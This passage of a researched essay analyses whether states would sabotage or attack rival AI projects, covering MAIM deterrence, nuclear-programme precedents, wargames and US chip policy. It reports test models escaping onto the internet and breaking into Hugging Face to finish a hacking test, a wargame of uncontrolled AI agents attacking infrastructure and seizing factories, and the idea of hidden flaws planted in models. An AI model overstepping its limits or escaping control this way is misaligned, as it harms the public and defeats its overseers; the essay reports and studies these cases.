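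### The dissenter who is right

The principle of conformity would have stopped some people who were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed publishing them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The post argues that social pressure, punishment and the difficulty of having good ideas already hold back most people who would act alone, so adding a rule against acting alone would slow progress.

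Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have benefited humanity overall by offsetting too much deference in the past. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) notes that a researcher who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials will probably reveal the side effects. He argues that the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would belong to all three groups.

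Discouraging dissent would also make the group's own decisions worse. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that agreement is strong evidence only when people have thought independently. In the example of five actors, a group that averages its members' estimates takes a harmful step 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 10% of the time if their errors are correlated. An intelligence agency therefore needs analysts who challenge the consensus about a rival's progress, even if none of them should be able to start an attack. Petrov's decision was also much easier to reverse than a missile launch. A leader who wrongly refuses to sabotage a rival can often change course if better evidence arrives, unless the rival crosses the threshold first.

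## Would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AI project?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, predicted that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and argued that this prospect could keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

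Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state races for superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project rather than wait, because every other state is in danger if it loses control of its AI and its rivals are at its mercy if it keeps control. A state that foresees this has little reason to race. They think this requires no treaty, only that governments recognise their situation, and they expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

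A rival could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and then attack data centres physically. In the extreme, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centres by moving them underground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

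"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would have to work to maintain a standoff in which each deters its rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other. By analogy, governments would agree not to fortify their data centres. They would also build the centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside, and make clear which countermeasures they would take and in what order. Better cyberweapons would reduce the need for missile strikes, and controls on chip smuggling would keep large AI projects out of the hands of leaders too reckless to deter.

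Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that nuclear deterrence worked because the victim of a first strike could still retaliate, whatever the attacker destroyed, so neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on first strikes succeeding. It also has a deadline, since a rival that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. A state relying on MAIM therefore can't wait for certainty before it acts, whereas a nuclear-armed state can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened.

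### Would anyone know when to act?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the arguments on both sides, drawing partly on a reply that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote to their critics. Delaney writes that China would probably notice an American intelligence explosion that took months or years, because China has capable spies and American developers are unlikely to keep them out. China might miss a much faster explosion, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead for China to prevent.

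Outsiders took nine months to learn of OpenAI's jump in pretraining progress, which suggests that a government can't rely on public information to track a rival's AI project. A spy inside the company could have known within days, so the delay doesn't tell us how much a government could learn by spying. But even spies would have trouble with the harder question of what a new system will let its owner do.

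Even a well-informed government would need to decide how much progress was too much. AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power a little at a time, never giving China an obvious moment to intervene.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also show its limits by starting with a small cyberattack, which would leave time to negotiate. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, warns that a rival can safely go right up to an explicit red line.

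A small cyberattack can work as a warning only if the victim recognises it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some forms of sabotage partly because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so an attack can be mistaken for bad luck. A developer that blames bad luck will lose time but then start again. China could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the deniability that made the attack safe.

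Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman were more pessimistic in an earlier essay, which Mazarr quotes. They argued that neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

The RAND critics also doubt that the threat is credible. They think neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks this underrates sabotage, because the most powerful chips are still concentrated in relatively few places. An attacker also might not have to destroy anything. If China claimed to have planted a hidden flaw in an American model, the US military might hesitate to use it.

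Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. Such a delay could erase the American lead or put China ahead, and the United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to slow its own AI, which would make a settlement easier. If China kept racing, the United States would probably escalate.

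The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers the possibility that automated research could fit a decade of AI progress into a year. A six-month interruption at that stage would hold back five years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. An attacker would therefore gain the most by waiting until this acceleration has begun, though that is also when waiting is most dangerous.

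### Would it stay limited?

Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and Delaney expects fear of escalation to restrain China. AI data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one training run could look like an attack on the whole country.

Countries usually deter such attacks by threatening retaliation, but a threat to respond in kind may not work against a country that is behind in AI. Mueller and his colleagues compare it with chess, where a losing player may happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leading country would have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's AI industry, and the rival might not believe that a president would risk war over a cyberattack of uncertain origin. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI would cost so little that even a small chance of success would make them worth trying.

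Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each.

| Claim | Estimate, if the earlier claims hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work as its proponents expect. The same figures imply a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but admits that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fight. If the second estimate were 30% instead of 60%, the chance that MAIM works would fall to about 13% and that of the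 most dangerous outcome to about 8%.

These are one researcher's guesses, and the first may be too high for now. According to the reports Mazarr cites, Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual contest in which wide adoption matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley.

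### A trap for the side that races

Many Americans who want their country to race for superintelligence argue that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes a race likely to provoke a war, because a rational rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

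A rival might decide not to sabotage or attack a US project for any of three reasons, but none of them does much to support the case for racing. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but the argument for racing assumes that it does. The United States might keep the project secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race, in which case the race is close and the United States could lose.

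The first way out is more realistic than Katzke and Futerman allow. The case for racing depends on China eventually recognising AGI's value, but China could do so too late to attack. The evidence that Beijing is not yet focused on AGI suggests that this is possible. Relying on this would be risky, however, because a public American crash programme could change China's mind.

Katzke and Futerman think the rival might prefer a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles to all-out war, which could be as disastrous as losing the race. It would be gambling that the response would also be limited. Having such options could make an attack more likely. They favor an agreement not to race, because in their model each state wants mutual restraint most and races only if it expects the other to, as in the earlier example with a shared cost of 30. An agreement would need some way to check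 that both sides were keeping it.

### The leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They found that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. Most writing on MAIM is instead about a country that is behind trying to stop the leader.

In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes an analysis of whether a state would attack a rival's AI project, based on four variables. These are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival growing strong enough to make excessive demands without fighting. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military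 advantages quickly and for a long time.

A state that alone has AGI might be more dangerous than one that is behind in the race. It can see how much power AGI brings, while a state that is behind before anyone has AGI has to guess. It may also have cyberweapons its rival can't stop and better defences against retaliation, so an attack would be more likely to work and retaliation would do less damage. But a state with a large lead has less to fear in the short term. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its own nuclear monopoly, though some people, including the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, contemplated preventive war.

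A later version of the abstract, under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely but compares the two motives for preventive "attacks" rather than preventive war. The change matters because a government could sabotage a laboratory without starting a war, and a low chance of war is weak evidence of how often such sabotage would happen.

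Some analysts in Washington are already discussing how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. *Superpowers and AGI*, by former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Stokes also said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*. But his report argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If dominance is not automatic, the case for a strike is weaker.

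Clark sees a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's findings. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become will prepare for it better, but they will also have more reason to attack.

Their advice on data centres also conflicts with MAIM. They recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities, so that an attacker can't stop a project by destroying a few buildings. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience too. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to remain easy to disable, because a state that can't be stopped might make a bid for dominance. Which advice is better depends on whether an attack or a successful bid is the greater danger. Hardening could also provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that even rumours of fortified data centres could frighten a rival into striking before the work was finished.

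### A game that both sides lose

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

Some invented numbers show the structure. Suppose each country gains 10 from AI if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage costs the victim 6 and is worth 2 to the attacker, because its rival is weaker. One country's payoffs are then:

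| | Rival leaves it alone | Rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rival alone | 10 | 4 |
| Sabotage the rival | 12 | 6 |

Sabotage always adds 2, so both countries end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition made caution easier in the earlier RAND model. The threat of retaliation may be less effective against sabotage, since a country can't punish an attack it mistakes for a software fault. When Root includes the growing risk of misuse, proliferation or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible again.

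Root's finding that sabotage can be the best move is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because sabotage need not lead to war. Root's model identifies the best move for a given set of payoffs, while Burdette and Demelash judge how likely leaders are to choose war once they have considered the damage it would do. In the example above, suppose each act of sabotage might start a war that lowers both countries' payoffs by 200. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 1%. An undetectable intrusion might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a data centre would not. Together, the two analyses suggest there will be much covert interference and few open attacks.

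Neither analysis can show how much interference to expect, because no one has measured the payoffs. For example, the gain of 2 could become a loss for a state that mainly wants to copy its rival's models.

### Would nuclear retaliation survive superintelligence?

The case for a preventive attack is much weaker if a rival with AGI could not conquer anyone. Fearon defends this view in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of those the enemy launched.

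Fearon thinks people go wrong by assuming AGI could do anything they can imagine, so he considers its limits. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not predict the outcome of a private coin toss, or which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing one. It also could not reliably forecast an event that depended on thousands of untested steps, such as finding and destroying every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead on the same day. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer.

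The threatened state could also respond by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and using weapons that a missile shield would not stop. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AGI made their missile submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the great powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon concludes that the chance of AGI producing decisive "wonder weapons" is too low to justify all-out racing or pre-emptive attacks.

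He concedes that AGI could improve a state's chances of a successful first strike without making success certain. He thinks a calculated attempt would still be unlikely, but in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he doubts such an AI is possible.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. Before modern medicine, for example, no one could have described a virus. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but if no one can foresee what superintelligence could do, a leader also can't be confident that it would bring dominance, and so has a weaker case for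 risking a nuclear war to stop it. The objection is stronger against planners who treat Fearon's conclusion as certain than against those who treat it as likely.

Even if Fearon is right, sabotage is not clearly less likely. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal would survive its rival's AGI, so it has less reason to sabotage the project, but its arsenal would also protect it from severe punishment if it did. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk wins even if its army is weaker. A country that believed its survival was at stake could accept more risk than one defending a data centre. His argument therefore suggests that a state doesn't need to attack openly to prevent conquest, but that a small covert attack would be relatively safe.

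### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel is how states responded when other countries tried to build nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that both were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state developing the weapons was highly autocratic.

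The table lists some of the best-known cases from that period and since.

| Case | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | The United States considered an attack and decided against it |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes | Soviet officials raised the idea with Americans but did not attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, and Iraq expanded a secret programme |
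| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Israel destroyed a reactor, and Syria did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet and Iran, around 2010 | No | A computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced |
| United States and North Korea, 2010s | Yes | The United States reportedly tried to sabotage weapons programmes electronically |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Air strikes badly damaged nuclear sites during a 12-day war |

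The Chinese case of the 1960s is the most relevant, because it involved the same two countries and a shift in power that American officials could foresee. China and the United States had fought each other in Korea a decade earlier, so all the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified were present. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy ask whether the Soviet leader Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

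A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would only delay China's nuclear program. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later, sooner than a recent American intelligence estimate had predicted. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

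Kennedy and Johnson received information about the same programme but differed in how much they feared its consequences. This supports Mueller's view that beliefs about a technology matter more than its actual effects. It also shows that a government can seriously consider an attack, see the programme advance faster than forecast, and still benefit from having waited.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed its target but may not have set back Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had not been firmly committed to building one, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret effort. Inspectors discovered the scale of that effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor had a better result for Israel. Israel said nothing about it in public for more than ten years, which made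 it easier for Syria's president to avoid retaliating.

Physical attacks on Iran in 2025 did far more damage to its nuclear programme than Stuxnet had, but American estimates of the resulting delay ranged from a few months to two years. In March 2026, during further fighting with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

No government in the table openly attacked a country that already had nuclear weapons. Such attacks have happened during wars that were already under way. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers at their airfields in 2025. If the reports about North Korea are right, the United States has also tried covert sabotage against a nuclear-armed state without causing a war. The record therefore suggests a very low rate of peacetime air strikes on Chinese or American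 AI, but it gives no useful upper limit for cyberattacks, since successful ones may never become public.

### What does not carry over to AI

Destroying a facility is less likely to stop an AI project than a nuclear bomb programme. A bomb programme needs a few unusual facilities that take years to replace, such as the Osirak reactor that Israel destroyed in Iraq. A developer that loses a data centre may still have copies of its model elsewhere and can rent or move chips to continue the work. The attacker would have to find those copies or destroy so much computing power that the developer couldn't run them.

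A short delay could matter more for an AI project than for a nuclear weapons program. Delaying China's first nuclear test from 1964 to 1966 would have changed little, because the weapons would still have been useful to it. But if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage, a few months could decide who that was. A delay too short to matter for a nuclear program might therefore be enough, but only if the attacker used the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

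Private ownership of AI data centres further weakens the comparison with strikes on nuclear reactors. The reactors at Osirak and in Syria belonged to governments, and few foreigners depended on them. Large AI data centres serve paying customers in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own, so a strike would do the attacker more diplomatic harm. Private ownership also gives the victim's government a reason to treat the attack as an ordinary crime against a company if it wants to avoid a war.

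The record of nuclear programmes may also understate the danger, because many of the physical attacks on them happened during wars with other causes. Mueller notes that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its army or its economy. Delaney agrees that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish in such a war. The war could also cripple both sides' AI projects, which depend on Taiwanese chips, even if neither government intended to stop the other's project.

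## What have decision-makers done, in exercises and in fact?

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked officials to role-play that decision. RAND runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour run.

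*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what it means and what the president should do. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. They don't prepare beforehand and needn't imitate the people who hold those jobs. Afterwards, RAND's analysts work out which judgements the advice depended on, and which plans and capabilities the players wished they had.

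### A Chinese moonshot

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario that resembles the case of the leader with the thin intelligence report. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players have to judge whether the Chinese timetable is realistic and whether the company's threshold is meaningful.

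Players who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously players took options that might speed up American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried most about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

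This fits the bargaining models, in which a larger expected shift in power strengthens the case for acting now. But belief in a lasting first-mover advantage may not have caused the advice, because an official who already distrusts China may readily accept both that belief and a tough response. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. One adviser could therefore tell the president to act this week while another with the same briefing advised waiting for better evidence.

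Many of the players' proposals were peaceful. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Chinese officials might see these measures as the start of a crash programme, even if American officials saw them as domestic policy. Because all the players advised Washington, the exercise could not test how Beijing would respond.

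### An attack on Los Angeles

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
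|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent that no one controls | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

The United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories. A government that had moved against China in the first week would now need China's help more than any other country's.

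The scenario is less far-fetched than its title makes it sound. According to *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking a hacking test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to complete the test. As with the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, no person had ordered this attack.

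When the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones. Uncertainty about who the attacker is can have the opposite effect. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes other cyber games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack. One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

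A government that fears a rival's AI project already knows whom it would attack. It is mostly uncertain about what will happen next, and that kind of uncertainty made RAND's players more aggressive. The cyber games are therefore less reassuring about preventive sabotage than about retaliation for an unexplained attack.

As a partial solution, RAND's players identified measures that would help regardless of who was responsible for the attack, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A government can take such steps alone without threatening anyone abroad.

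### Officials who hesitated

In other exercises the main danger was delay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government loses most of its influence over the problem.

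The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. They could not check the model's risks independently and had to rely on what its developer told them. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, and they found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

The attackers in the Europeans' scenario were criminals, and no rival state was about to gain a lasting advantage, so hesitating was less risky. Their hesitation therefore doesn't establish that Europeans are more cautious than Americans.

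Americans also asked for better information when the scenario included a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The capability players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. They struggled to decide which enemy actions should trigger escalation.

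### How much the RAND exercises can show

The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one group, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked for people who knew about AI or worked for agencies that AGI might affect, then invited others its AI experts recommended. These players probably take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

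The players also had only two hours, and no lives depended on their decisions. That could have made them bolder than real officials, who have careers and lives to protect, or calmer, because they didn't feel the fear of a real attack. The designers chose the crisis, so a scenario that begins with China rushing to build AGI can't show how likely China is to do so. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are good evidence of which questions divide advisers, but weak evidence of how often a president would take drastic action.

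### Games with an opponent

In Intelligence Rising, a game that began at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, each side faces a rival who can respond. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A team that develops the most advanced AI rolls dice to determine whether that AI is safe.

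In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the other to stop it from finishing, often with a cyber operation to halt or steal its research. When neither government did much to control its companies, American firms tended to get ahead but neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with force. When players portrayed national leaders more realistically, the race more often ended in last-minute negotiations, but these usually failed for lack of time.

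A few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, but when the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and agreed on strict verification.

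The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power. They suggest this may be because rivals could see a military build-up, while teams could develop cyber power in private. Players also seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms. Both observations support the expectation that covert interference with AI projects will be more common than open attacks.

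These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games were in Britain and seven in the United States, and five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Companies usually outran governments that failed to act early, but the designers had built the game to produce that result.

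The attacks on the leader are more informative because the players chose them. But the rules encouraged those attacks by rewarding teams for winning. Players also knew the game would soon end, so they had little reason to fear the retaliation and other consequences that real governments would have to live with.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The team's choice shows how quickly informed people can take a drastic measure. The increased risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement, not a decision by a Chinese official.

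In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The politicians spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later attacked the software that schedules cargo. Because the designers had assigned the agent to attack, the exercise is better evidence of weak points in American logistics than of whether China would choose to attack them.

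### What Washington has done

Ordinary motives are enough to explain a real-world decision if the actor would have made the same decision even if AI were improving slowly and everyone knew where their rivals stood.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme is hard to explain that way. The Commission advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China, so tough recommendations are part of its normal work. But a crash programme makes sense only if AGI might arrive soon and it matters who builds it first, so expectations of rapid progress probably did shape the proposal. Still, advisers can recommend such a programme without having to pay for it or deal with China's response, so the proposal is weak evidence of what a president would do.

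Officials might talk about winning an AI race even without rapid progress or uncertainty. America's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to "win this race", but politicians describe many kinds of economic competition this way. Companies also benefit from this language. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has opposed copyright restrictions by arguing that they would hurt America in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". These companies may believe what they say, but they would have a reason to say it even if AI were advancing slowly.

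Chip policy is a better guide to what the US government believes, because it costs American companies sales. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

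Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

Yet the same government had also loosened its controls. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and conclude that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Allowing those sales would make little sense if the government expected China to build AGI within months and thought this would be decisive. Its restrictions on remote access, however, show that it cared about more than exports. Both decisions fit an ordinary attempt to keep a technological lead while letting companies earn money from older products.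 Rapid progress may have made the remote-access loophole seem more urgent, but a government would want to close it in a slow contest too.

A rule made for ordinary reasons can frighten a rival. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies risk causing a conflict and undermining global work on AI safety. In the bargaining models, a state that expects to keep weakening has a reason to act early. But the United States has tightened its chip controls several times since 2022, and China has not invaded Taiwan. That is mildly reassuring, although it can't rule out a small increase in an already small risk.

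### What companies have done

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Commercial competition is enough to explain this pace, though a foreign analyst might see a sprint towards AGI. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 at coding for about half the cost per task. Such a price cut would do little to help a company gain global dominance, but it is a normal way to win customers.

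Speed still matters in that commercial contest, because when rivals release a new model every few weeks, a company can lose its lead by spending an extra month on safety testing. But we can't tell from release dates alone whether anyone skipped tests, since a company can release models often by testing several at once.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) judged that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found less clear evidence that it was better at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model.

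General customers therefore waited about two months. The delay is consistent with the racing models, in which a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. Uncertainty was a reason for caution here, since Anthropic could not know what attackers would do with the model or undo the damage afterwards. Commercial motives may also have played a part, because being known for a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Nor was the restraint entirely the company's own choice, since the White House asked it that spring not to give more customers access. The episode shows that a leading company can hold back briefly, but not that it would do so if a competitor were a week behind.

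### A slowdown and a lawsuit

In September 2026, leaders of American AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. On 18 September, subscribers to their chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

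Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to sell less or to improve their products more slowly. A company can slow down alone without that legal risk but may lose its customers, so each company has less to lose if all of them slow down together, though they then risk breaking the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) later consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

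The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company lawyer who reads about it has a good reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with competitors. Each company then has to guess what the others will do, like the countries in the prisoner's dilemma, so in this case a law written for ordinary markets adds to the pressure to act alone.

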